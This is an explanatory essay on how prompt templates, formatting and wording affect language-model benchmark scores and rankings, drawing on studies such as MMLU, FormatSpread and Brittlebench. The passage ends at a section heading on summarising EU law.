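# Why an unrefined prompt is not a neutral baseline for evaluating language models

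## What a prompt contributes to a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to measure what large language models can do, and usually publish one number per model. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. A model that scores 86% on MMLU picked the right option for 86% of the test questions when they were asked in a particular way, using a prompt that somebody had to write.

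An evaluation program inserts each question into a prompt template, which is fixed text with a slot for the question, and sends the resulting prompt to the model. The model takes in the prompt as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains two ways to get an answer from these probabilities. The program can have the model write an answer by repeatedly choosing a token and appending it to the text, or it can compare the probabilities of the possible answers without having the model write anything. A rule, a program or another language model then marks each answer, and the evaluation program averages the marks.

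Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, write this procedure as equations. With slightly different letters, they come to:

$$S(m,p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(y_i,\; m(p(x_i))\big)$$

The template $p$ turns the i-th question, $x_i$, into the full prompt, $p(x_i)$. The model $m$ then produces the answer $m(p(x_i))$. The grader $J$ compares that answer with the correct one, $y_i$, and gives a mark, typically 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The score $S(m,p)$ is the average mark over all $n$ questions.

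The score is a sum over questions, so a longer test averages out the luck of which questions came up. It does not remove the effect of the prompt $p$, because the same $p$ appears in every term. Sadjoli and colleagues nevertheless omit $p$ when they label the score of a fixed template, naming only the model, and leaderboards do the same.

When two models take a test under the same prompt $p$, its effect cancels out of the comparison only if changing the prompt would move both scores by the same amount. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where it did not, on MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations from patient notes. With the usual prompt of HELM, an evaluation program from Stanford, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 21.0% and o3 Mini scored 34.0%. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose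 to 35.3% and o3 Mini only to 34.2%. The gap shrank from 13 points to 1.1, which is within the margin of about three points on each score. This is probably because o3 Mini is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps whether or not the prompt asks for them.

The effect of $p$ is sometimes small, and nothing above establishes its size in general. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a test of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, using different prompts and temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens). Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, a score in that range has a standard error of about three points, and the differences were not statistically significant.

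Outsiders often cannot check how much the prompt contributed to a score, because the people who ran the test did not publish $p$. Averaging over 16 runs, Epoch AI once measured 55% on GPQA-Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a published score of 65%. It attributed the gap to evaluation settings but could not identify which ones, since evaluators often do not report the prompt and the temperature.

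### The parts of a prompt

Sadjoli and colleagues split a prompt into a system prompt, task instructions, optional worked examples and the question itself. The system prompt is a standing message that comes before everything else and usually gives the model a role. OpenAI's page for *simple-evals*, the small library behind its published scores, lists "You are a helpful assistant" as the system prompt for GPT-4.1 and none for the o-series reasoning models, which do not support one.

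The instruction describes the task and sometimes how to do it. The standard prompt for SimpleBench, a multiple-choice reasoning test, is reproduced by Epoch AI and contains a statement that the model is an expert at reasoning, a request to think step by step, and a required format for the last line. For o-series models, the SimpleBench team made a second version without the request to think step by step.

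Worked examples are sample questions with their answers filled in. Evaluators call a prompt with such examples few-shot and a prompt without them zero-shot. Adding examples can raise a benchmark score considerably. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% on MMLU with up to five examples and about 37.7% with none, compared with 25% for guessing.

A prompt also has a layout and an answer format, which are easy to overlook because they look like typography. Layout covers line breaks, spaces, labels such as "Question:" and the brackets around option letters. The answer format is what the prompt asks the model to produce, and it can change without changing the task. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, gives the example of judging whether a review is favourable. The prompt can ask for the label "positive" or "negative", or for a "yes" or "no" answer to whether the review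 is positive.

Here is one invented question in the template of the original MMLU code, without its worked examples:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about astronomy.

Which planet takes the least time to orbit the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Earth
Answer:
```

And here it is in the template that OpenAI's gpt-oss code applies to GPQA-Diamond:

```
Which planet takes the least time to orbit the Sun?

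(A) Venus
(B) Mercury
(C) Mars
(D) Earth

Express your final answer as the corresponding option 'A', 'B', 'C', or 'D'.
```

The correct answer is B both times. These are equivalent prompts, meaning that they set the same task and have the same correct answers but differ in wording or layout. A person would hardly notice the difference, but it could affect a model's answer, because the MMLU template ends where a letter is the obvious next token, while the gpt-oss template is a request that leaves room to reason first. In a large 2024 study of paraphrased instructions, Mizrahi and colleagues found that rewording alone can change scores and rankings.

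Agents are models that carry out long tasks with tools. In tests, they run inside a program called a scaffold, which includes the prompt and supplies the tools. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It is hard to say how much of that comes from the prompt, because the tools change too.

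### Where unrefined prompts come from

An unrefined prompt is one that an evaluator uses without testing alternatives. It can be the evaluator's own first attempt, the prompt that comes with a benchmark, or the question alone.

First-attempt prompts are common in research that uses language models as tools. In *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026) reviewed 286 papers from three leading software-engineering conferences and found no indication in 53.5% of them that the researchers had refined their prompts. About 44% described different prompt variants and gave results for them, and about 59% gave a reason for the prompt's design. These figures cover only what was reported, so some researchers may have tried several prompts without mentioning it. Researchers doing this kind of work write the prompt themselves, for their own task and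 whichever model they have at hand, which in this sample was most often GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4.

Social scientists who use models to label texts or simulate survey answers work in much the same way. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined 50 such measurement tasks in 27 papers from flagship journals. The researchers who ran these tasks refined the prompt against reference data, such as human labels, for only ten of them, nine times by informal trial and error and once with an automated method. Desai and colleagues found that design choices varied widely and often looked arbitrary.

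A default prompt, the one supplied by a benchmark or evaluation program, has more authority, and MMLU's has a clear origin. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote it in 2020 to test GPT-3. It opens with the line about multiple-choice questions shown above, includes as many as five fixed examples per subject, and ends with "Answer:". Their code then compares the probabilities of the four letters. These choices suit a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been further trained to follow requests. In a course lecture, *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains that base models cannot handle a bare question, so evaluators gave them a pattern to continue. By early 2025, he says, everyone was using zero-shot prompts for models trained to follow requests. OpenAI likewise calls few-shot and role-playing prompts carryovers from base models and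 from models that were worse at following instructions.

A benchmark often has several default prompts, and an evaluator who uses "the default" gets the one in whichever library is already installed. GPQA-Diamond came with its own evaluation code, which Epoch AI says is no longer used to run the benchmark. Epoch AI compared four libraries that have replaced that code and found four different prompt templates. Only two of the templates include an instruction to think step by step, and the libraries' default temperatures range from 0 to 1.

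Publication does not guarantee that anyone tried the prompt on many models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found that the template for one of them, CyberMetric, contained a literal placeholder in its answer format, which four models misread. All four gave valid responses once the auditors removed it. In another benchmark, SecEval, the general instruction was to select the correct answers, but some questions were worded as if they had only one. On the 927 questions with several correct answers, eight models gave a single choice between 10.1% and 33.0% of the time. Someone who saw only the scores would mistake these failures for gaps in security knowledge.

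Even a bare question, to which the evaluator adds nothing, is not neutral, because somebody wrote it, usually for people. The students who gathered MMLU's questions took them from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. Candidates in those exams know from the setting that they should mark one option rather than write an essay, but a model has only the text. A model's interface may also require evaluators to add text to the question. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, found that Anthropic's interface for Claude 2 rejected any prompt that did not follow a set dialogue format, so they had to add that format to their prompts.

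### Three things "neutral" can mean

People who call an unrefined prompt a neutral baseline may mean that it is the same for every model, that nobody chose it to favour a result, or that it is typical of real use. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

A shared leaderboard is meant to compare models under the same conditions. Mai and Liang set out to give every model identical MMLU prompts because developers had been reporting scores under many different conditions. Apart from the Claude 2 problem, the exception was Claude 3, which answered in full sentences where the grader expected a letter, so they added "Answer with only a single letter" to its prompt. Whether this made the comparison more or less equal depends on whether equality means the same text or the same understanding of the task. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International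 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends always grading all models the same way. Under this guidance, how strictly to standardise prompts depends on the goal, since a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one.

An evaluator can favour a result through the choice of prompt. Mai and Liang describe a Google blog post that compared Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 on MMLU using different prompts. Gemini scored 90.04% with an elaborate method that had the model reason before answering, while GPT-4's score came from the ordinary five-example prompt. With that ordinary prompt, Gemini scored 83.7%, below the 86.4% that Mai and Liang list as GPT-4's reported score. An evaluator can still improve a prompt without introducing this bias. The International Network advises tuning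 the prompt on one set of questions, reporting results on a separate set, and recording every change. Trying no alternatives also prevents an evaluator from choosing a prompt for its results, which is probably much of the appeal of unrefined prompts, but an unrefined prompt can still help one model by accident.

A prompt is typical if it resembles the prompts people use outside the test. The International Network calls this external validity and recommends that prompt format and style of interaction approximate the conditions in which people will use the model. OpenAI says it chose short zero-shot instructions for *simple-evals* for this reason. But typical prompts differ between users. Someone chatting on a phone types a line, while a company building a product may use prompt optimization, a search for the wording that gives a model its best score. Sadjoli and colleagues, most of whom work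 at the software company SAP, call prompt optimization common industry practice.

Suppose a company wants to show that its model sorts customer emails better than a rival's. Its staff try twenty templates on the test emails and keep the one that gives their model the widest lead. They send that exact text to both models, formatted like a school exam with five solved examples. Both models get the same prompt, but the staff chose it to favor their own, and it doesn't resemble anything the company's customers would send. If the staff had instead picked an exam-style template at random for each model, the choice would not have been rigged, but the models would have been tested with different prompts, and those prompts would be no closer to real use.

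## How formatting and wording change a model's answers

### Why a harmless edit can flip an answer

A language model computes its probabilities from the exact sequence of tokens in the prompt. Templates with "Answer:" and "ANSWER:" mean the same thing, but they are different inputs and almost never produce identical probabilities. The difference is usually too small to matter, but it can change the answer when the leading options have nearly equal probabilities.

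Suppose a model is asked which planet orbits the Sun in the least time, and it gives B (Mercury) a probability of 0.45 and A (Venus) 0.42. The natural logarithms of these probabilities differ by only 0.07, so a prompt edit that raises A's log probability by 0.1 relative to B's makes A the answer. If the probabilities were instead 0.90 for B and 0.05 for A, the gap would be 2.9 and the same edit would not change the answer. Edits therefore change answers mostly on questions where the top options have similar probabilities. Some of these changes turn a right answer into a wrong one and some do the opposite, so many answers can change while the average score barely moves.

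When the model writes out its answer, a small shift has more chances to affect it, because one different word early in a calculation can change the result.

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a model which animal does not lay eggs, with chickens, dogs, frogs and turtles as the options. The model correctly chose B, dogs, but when they changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template, it chose A, chickens.

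Some edits change the token sequence more than others. A model's vocabulary has single tokens for common words, while rare or misspelled words are split into pieces, so one typo can replace a single token with several. Vocabularies also differ between models. Qin and colleagues mention that Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while Qwen3-8B has one token for the whole word. The same edit can therefore change one model's input more than another's.

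Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, describe the effect of such changes mathematically. A model turns the prompt into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and revises them layer by layer. It computes the probabilities of the next token from the last one. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states of two equivalent prompts at some layer, and let $\pi(y \mid h)$ be the probability of the correct answer $y$. If the two states are close together, then

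$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \;\approx\; \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^{\top}\,(h_1 - h_0)$$

The gradient, $\nabla_h$, gives the rate at which the log probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, which puts a ceiling on the difference:

$$\big|\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\big| \;\le\; \big\|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\big\| \cdot \big\|h_1 - h_0\big\|$$

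Liu and Chu found that the last factor, the distance between equivalent prompts, grew in Llama3.2-3B from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank along the way, but the ceiling still rose. If the distance had shrunk towards zero instead, the answers would have had to agree. For comparison, ResNet-101, an image classifier they trained, moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its depth.

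A high upper bound allows a large difference but does not cause one, and an approximation meant for small distances may be poor at a distance of 70. Liu and Chu also ran a more direct test by forcing the two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer. Sensitivity fell, but that is roughly what we would expect after most of the difference was removed. All 11 of their models have at most 4 billion parameters, so the details may not apply to frontier models.

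In their comparison of different edits, typos moved Qwen1.5-4B's hidden state the most, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then synonyms. This order makes sense if the main disturbance comes from breaking up tokens, though a human reader might expect the reverse because a synonym is a different word and a typo is not.

Liu and Chu also compared the influence of the template with that of the question. They combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each dataset and looked at the logit, the raw score that a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. In nine of the 11 models, the template explained more of the variation in the logit than the question did. This does not mean that the template decides more answers than the question, because a template can raise the logits of all four answer letters together and leave the answer unchanged.

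An answer that stays the same can also hide a good deal of change inside the model. To look for it, Qin and colleagues blanked out words of a question in every combination and recorded $v$, the log-odds of the correct answer. The joint effect of two words is what is left after subtracting what each contributes alone:

$$I_{\{a,b\}} = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\text{neither})$$

They computed the effects of larger groups of words in a similar way. In the question about eggs, switching to "ANSWERS" barely changed the joint effect of "lay" and "eggs", from 0.62 to 0.61, but the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to -0.06. Even on questions where the answer stayed the same, most of the sizeable effects changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half, so an unchanged answer is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. It is unclear how much of this matters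 in ordinary use, because blanking out words produces sentences that nobody would write.

Across 50 open models, Qin and colleagues found less of this internal instability in larger models and in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Worked examples in the prompt also reduced it. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, were generally more sensitive than models that use the whole network.

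The task probably matters too. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, had one model answer 12,000 instructions and ten rewrites of each, and had another model rate the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions whose answers had higher average ratings had less variable ratings, and the two measures shared about 70% of their variance. Some of this relationship comes from the rating scale, because ratings that average near the top have little room to vary. Some of the rewrites also added ambiguity or unrelated background, so not all the prompts were equivalent.

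### What researchers found in GPT-3 and Llama 2

Some prompts push a model's answers in a predictable direction. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed that when a prompt contained worked examples, GPT-3 favoured the label that appeared most often among them and the label of the last example. It also favoured answers that are common words in general text. Reordering the same four examples could move its accuracy on a film-review task from 54%, little better than guessing, to 93%.

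"Calibrate Before Use" measured how strongly a prompt favored each answer by putting "N/A" where the review should be. To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose GPT-3 then gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 and "negative" 0.3. If a real review gets 0.6 and 0.4, the uncorrected answer is positive, even though "positive" is less probable than it was with "N/A". Dividing each probability by its "N/A" value gives 0.86 for positive and 1.33 for negative, so the corrected answer is negative. The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on some tasks. Without it, a benchmark would have counted errors caused by the prompt as a weakness of GPT-3.

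Whereas Mizrahi and colleagues reworded the instructions, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. Their tool, FormatSpread, generates plausible formats by varying the separators, spaces, capital letters and numbering of options. It then reports the spread, which is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats. Testing every format on every question would take a lot of computation, so FormatSpread starts with small batches of questions and does more of its testing on formats that look like the best or the worst.

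For Llama-2-13B, the spread between the best and worst formats reached 76 points on one task. This well-known figure is the extreme case. Over 53 tasks, with ten formats sampled for each, the median spread was about 7.5 points. Trying more formats can widen this gap but not narrow it. An evaluator who picks a single format without testing it will usually get a score somewhere between the two extremes and can't know where. Sclar and colleagues also found that larger models, extra examples and training on instructions did not remove the effect. This is compatible with what Qin and colleagues found, since a factor can reduce sensitivity and still leave much of it.

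### Brittlebench

Llama 2 is an old model, and the problem might have disappeared as models improved. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Brittlebench*, a project from Meta, using newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They edited the questions of eight benchmarks in ways meant to leave the correct answers unchanged. Six of the benchmarks are multiple-choice (MMLU, GPQA, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA and LogiQA). The other two are HumanEval, which tests coding, and GSM8K, which consists of maths word problems.

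The edits fall into four types, shown here with invented examples:

| Type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, missing small words, stray spaces, merged or split words | Whcih planet tkaes the least tiem to orbit the Sun? |
| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end | """""Which planet takes the least time to orbit the Sun?""""" |
| Augmentation | An added persona, emotional phrase or explanation | You are an astronomer. Which planet takes the least time to orbit the Sun? |
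| Paraphrase | New wording, written by GPT-4o | Which of these planets goes around the Sun fastest? |

Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check whether the riskiest word-level edits had damaged 2,400 edited multiple-choice questions. It found five that had lost information needed for the answer. On a sample that human experts also labelled, its labels matched theirs 94% of the time.

The next table gives accuracy on the unedited multiple-choice questions without worked examples, and then the percentage points lost under the worst edit of each type. All figures are averages over the six benchmarks.

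| Model | Unedited | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
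| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The worst of six word-level edits lowered every model's score. Claude Opus 4.5 lost the least, at 6.5 points, but Llama 3.1 70B lost only slightly more, at 7.1, and GPT-5 lost about as much as the smallest open models. Averaged over all six edits, the loss is 3.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.5 for GPT-5 and 2.5 for Qwen3-32B. These are heavy edits. The typo program gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, and few people make that many. Adding spaces around punctuation lowered Claude's score by only 0.2 points.

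Padding is more relevant to the choice between two tidy templates, because it leaves every word intact. Claude was fairly stable, losing 1.9 points with quotation marks and gaining 1.5 with spaces. Several open models lost much more. With quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 43.5% to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Confusion alone should not make a model do worse than guessing, so the grading program probably failed to find an answer in some of its outputs. Some researchers attribute most prompt sensitivity to such grading problems.

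Paraphrases made little difference to any model except GPT-5, which lost 5.7 points, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4 after accounting for the choice of benchmarks. For the two Llama 3.1 models, all three kinds of paraphrase raised the average score by about two to three points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. If so, the original wording was lowering these models' scores, and the small losses elsewhere are weak evidence of how models would handle rewording by people.

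In the unedited scores, Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, came out ahead of GPT-5. This is more likely because GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to minimal than because Qwen3-4B knows more. Romanou and colleagues chose this setting to save computing costs and say that many other evaluators do the same. GPT-5's losses may therefore be a poor guide to how it performs when it has time to reason.

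The HumanEval and GSM8K tests covered only Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Word-level edits cut Qwen's HumanEval score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model often had the right logic but copied the damaged words into its code, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the code no longer ran. It is debatable whether an edit that breaks the names in a program leaves the task unchanged, and the check with GPT-5 covered only multiple-choice questions. On GSM8K, padding lowered Qwen's score from 65.1% to 20.5%. Added text raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 53.8% to 65.6%, so the default prompt had understated it by almost 12 points.

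Edits can also compound. In Qwen3-8B on MMLU, some pairs of edits caused drops of up to about 45%, far more than either edit alone. The result also depended on which edit came first. Adding more typos fairly steadily lowered the scores of the two models tested, while extra spaces and line breaks had irregular effects.

If an edit to the prompt lowered every model's score by the same amount, their ranking would not change. Romanou and colleagues found that a single edit changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure counts any change of order, including a swap between two neighbours, which still leaves a rank correlation of 0.94 between the old and new orders (1 for identical orders, -1 for reversed ones). Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B started less than two points apart on average, so a small change could swap them. Some edits changed the order much more, with an average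 rank correlation of 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks, compared with 0.91 for spaces around punctuation. Rankings were steadier when the prompt contained worked examples.

Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 slightly less sensitive to typos, missing small words and extra spaces. Without reasoning, these edits lowered its accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2%, a loss of 2.79 points. With reasoning, they lowered it from 93.0% to 90.6%, a loss of 2.38 points. Reasoning gives a model a chance to restate a garbled question before answering, but the edits also lowered the quality of the reasoning, as rated by GPT-5, which may be why it did not help more.

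This experiment also gives an idea of how many changes in individual answers an average can hide. Asking Claude for reasoning corrected 3,413 of its 83,870 answers and made 1,454 right answers wrong. The score rose by 2.3 points, but 5.8% of the answers went from right to wrong or wrong to right.

### Separating hard questions from sensitive answers

To capture such flips, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of a model's marks into a part due to the questions and a part due to the prompts. Let $Y_{ij}$ be the mark, 1 or 0, on question $i$ under wording $j$. Let $q_i$ be the average mark on question $i$ over all wordings, and let $p$ be the average over everything. The distance of any mark from the overall average has two parts:

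$$Y_{ij} - p = (q_i - p) + (Y_{ij} - q_i)$$

Now square both sides and average over all questions and wordings. The cross term, $2(q_i - p)(Y_{ij} - q_i)$, averages to zero, because the deviations $Y_{ij} - q_i$ within each question add up to zero. This leaves

$$\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_i\,(q_i - p)^2}_{\text{item difficulty}} \;+\; \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_i\; q_i(1-q_i)}_{\text{prompt effect}}$$

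The variance of marks that are all 0 or 1 depends only on their average, which is why it takes the forms $p(1-p)$ and $q_i(1-q_i)$. A question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to the prompt effect.

Suppose a model answers three questions under four wordings:

| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | $q_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
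| Unstable | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the marks are 1, so $p = 0.5$ and the total variance is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The item part is $(0.25 + 0 + 0.25)/3 = 0.167$, and the prompt part is $(0 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 0.083$, so the prompt accounts for a third of the variance. An evaluator would report a score of 67% with wording 1 and 33% with wording 2.

The prompt share can be large even if the score is the same for every wording. If we add a fourth question with the marks 0, 1, 0, 1, every wording gives a score of exactly 50%, but the prompt share rises to half because the marks on two of the four questions change with the wording. Brittlebench found a prompt share of about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones, but this does not mean that half of a model's score comes from the prompt.

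The prompt's share of the variance was over half on MMLU and GPQA, while item difficulty dominated on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that once most models know the material, they differ mainly in how they handle messy input. That may be right for MMLU, but on GPQA, guessing seems at least as likely an explanation for the weaker models. A model that guesses at random among four options has about the same chance of being right on every question. Because its options are nearly tied, small prompt edits often flip its answers, and most of the variance counts as a prompt effect.

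Random variation between runs also raises the prompt share. A fuller version of the split has a third term for answers that change when the same prompt is run again, but estimating it requires several runs per prompt. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so their prompt share includes any such variation, and they describe that share as an upper bound. The share also depends on the edits. Misspelling half the words will produce a higher share than only moving a colon, so the numbers are useful for comparing models under the same edits but less useful as a general measure of sensitivity.

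### Consistency in the newest models

Models newer than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, make far fewer mistakes on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these newer models answer such questions correctly every time. The benchmark, which Google released in November 2026, contains 544 text and image prompts that most people would find simple, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

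The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and given several tries, they all solved every family of prompt variants. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and across the variants in a family. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best by this measure, with 92.4%. For the weakest model, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently was 80 points.

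Part of the drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each independent try gets four in a row right only 89% of the time, even if the prompt never changes. Some variants also change the objects in the question as well as the wording or layout, so they are not equivalent prompts. The consistency score therefore mixes the effect of rewording with randomness and small differences between tasks.

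Kelly and colleagues also kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got it wrong at least once in four tries. Their results therefore don't measure how often the newest models fail on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. So the best models probably have little trouble with wording on easy questions in plain text, although a hard benchmark will still contain questions on which their top answers are nearly tied.

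## What a short casual prompt leaves for the model to decide

A short casual prompt leaves parts of the task unstated. Someone who asks a chatbot "What should I cook tonight?" hasn't mentioned a budget, an allergy or how long the answer should be. The model will still answer, and its training largely determines how long the answer is and what kind of cook it suits. Developers train chat models partly on ratings of sample answers, so the length, tone and layout that raters liked tend to become the defaults.

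*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so conflicting answers can all be valid. Casual prompts are nearly always underspecified, though long prompts can be too.

### A bare "Summarize this"

Suppose an evaluator pastes in a three-page council notice about new parking rules and types "Summarize this" above it. Two invented models could fill the gaps like this:

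| Left open | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 50 words | 300 words |
| Format | One paragraph | Headings and bullet points |
| Reader | A resident | A council official |
| Emphasis | The new fees and the start date | Every rule, in the notice's order |
| Reasoning | Starts the summary at once | Lists the main points first |
| Declining | Summarises a complaint about a named neighbour | Leaves the complaint out for privacy |

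Suppose the grader has a reference summary with ten facts. Model A's summary contains four of them and nothing else. Model B's contains nine, plus nine details that the reference omits. If the grader measures the share of reference facts that each summary includes, A scores 40% and B 90%. If it measures the share of each summary that appears in the reference, A scores 100% and B 50%. Neither result shows which model summarises better, because each might have written the other's summary if the prompt had asked for it. There is also no correct length to judge them against. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for overlong answers, acknowledges that no universal standard exists.

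Reasoning before answering can matter a lot on calculations, though it may matter little for a summary. For example, an instruction to work step by step raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's medical score but left o3 Mini's almost unchanged.

Benchmarks contain many questions as open as this one. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to label 3,580 queries from five evaluation datasets. About 76% were open-ended, 19% subjective and 18% lacked information needed for an answer (a query could have several labels). They then supplied the missing context as follow-up questions and answers about details such as how much the user already knew about biology.

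The added context reversed a comparison between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. With bare queries, human evaluators preferred Gemini 49% of the time and GPT-4o 40%. When both the models and the evaluators saw the context, GPT-4o led 53% to 33%. When only the evaluators saw it, Gemini stayed ahead, 51% to 41%, so for these evaluators the reversal seems to come from how the models used the context. People judged only 100 queries per setting, and Gemini's lead on bare queries could be due to chance. With language models as judges, the reversal was larger. Gemini led 53% to 39% without the context, and GPT-4o led 68% to 32% with it.

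Gemini 1.5 Pro's ratings in Malaviya and colleagues' study suggest that GPT-4o's default answers suited people with a basic grasp of the topic better than experts, and Western, better-off, young or middle-aged users better than others. Human ratings agreed with Gemini's only moderately on age and weakly on income, so this result is tentative. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) takes a similar approach to legal systems, putting the same questions to models in English and Chinese without naming a country and recording whose institutions each answer assumes.

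### How often the defaults are good enough

A default can be what the user wanted. Yang and colleagues tested how often this happens by collecting 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of a task's requirements and omitted the other ten. They rotated which ten they stated so they could compare how often answers met the same requirement when it was stated and when it was omitted.

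Omitting a requirement lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6 points on average. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. This share was highest for format requirements (70.7%) and lowest for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning travellers about the weather (22.9%). A casual prompt is therefore a poor test of whether the model can handle special cases, though it is a decent test of whether an answer will look right.

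These defaults also change between versions of a model. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and August 2024, the model became on average 48% less likely to write skimmable answers. An evaluator who ran the same casual prompt on both versions could record this as a loss of ability, even if the newer version would have written skimmable answers if asked.

Stating every requirement only partly solves the problem, because models can miss a larger share of them when the list is long. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B met 98.7% of requirements when the prompt contained only one. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 79.7%. Newer models probably handle long lists better, but there is still a good reason to leave out requirements a model meets without being told.

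When a prompt for an agent leaves something out, the completion rate doesn't always show the damage. *AM-Bench* (2026) removed the goal, context or constraints from task prompts, or made them unclear. An unclear goal lowered the completion rate by 57.2 points. Unclear context added about 67,000 tokens per task without making success more likely. When the constraints were removed, agents completed slightly more tasks than with the full prompt, but every completed run failed the constraint checks.

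Arbitrary details of layout can also determine what a prompt leaves open. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026), a study of vague financial queries, models with several labelled candidates to choose from tended to present them in the order they appeared in the data. Swapping the columns changed which plan came first in 61 of 84 pairs of answers.

### Three prompts for summarising EU law

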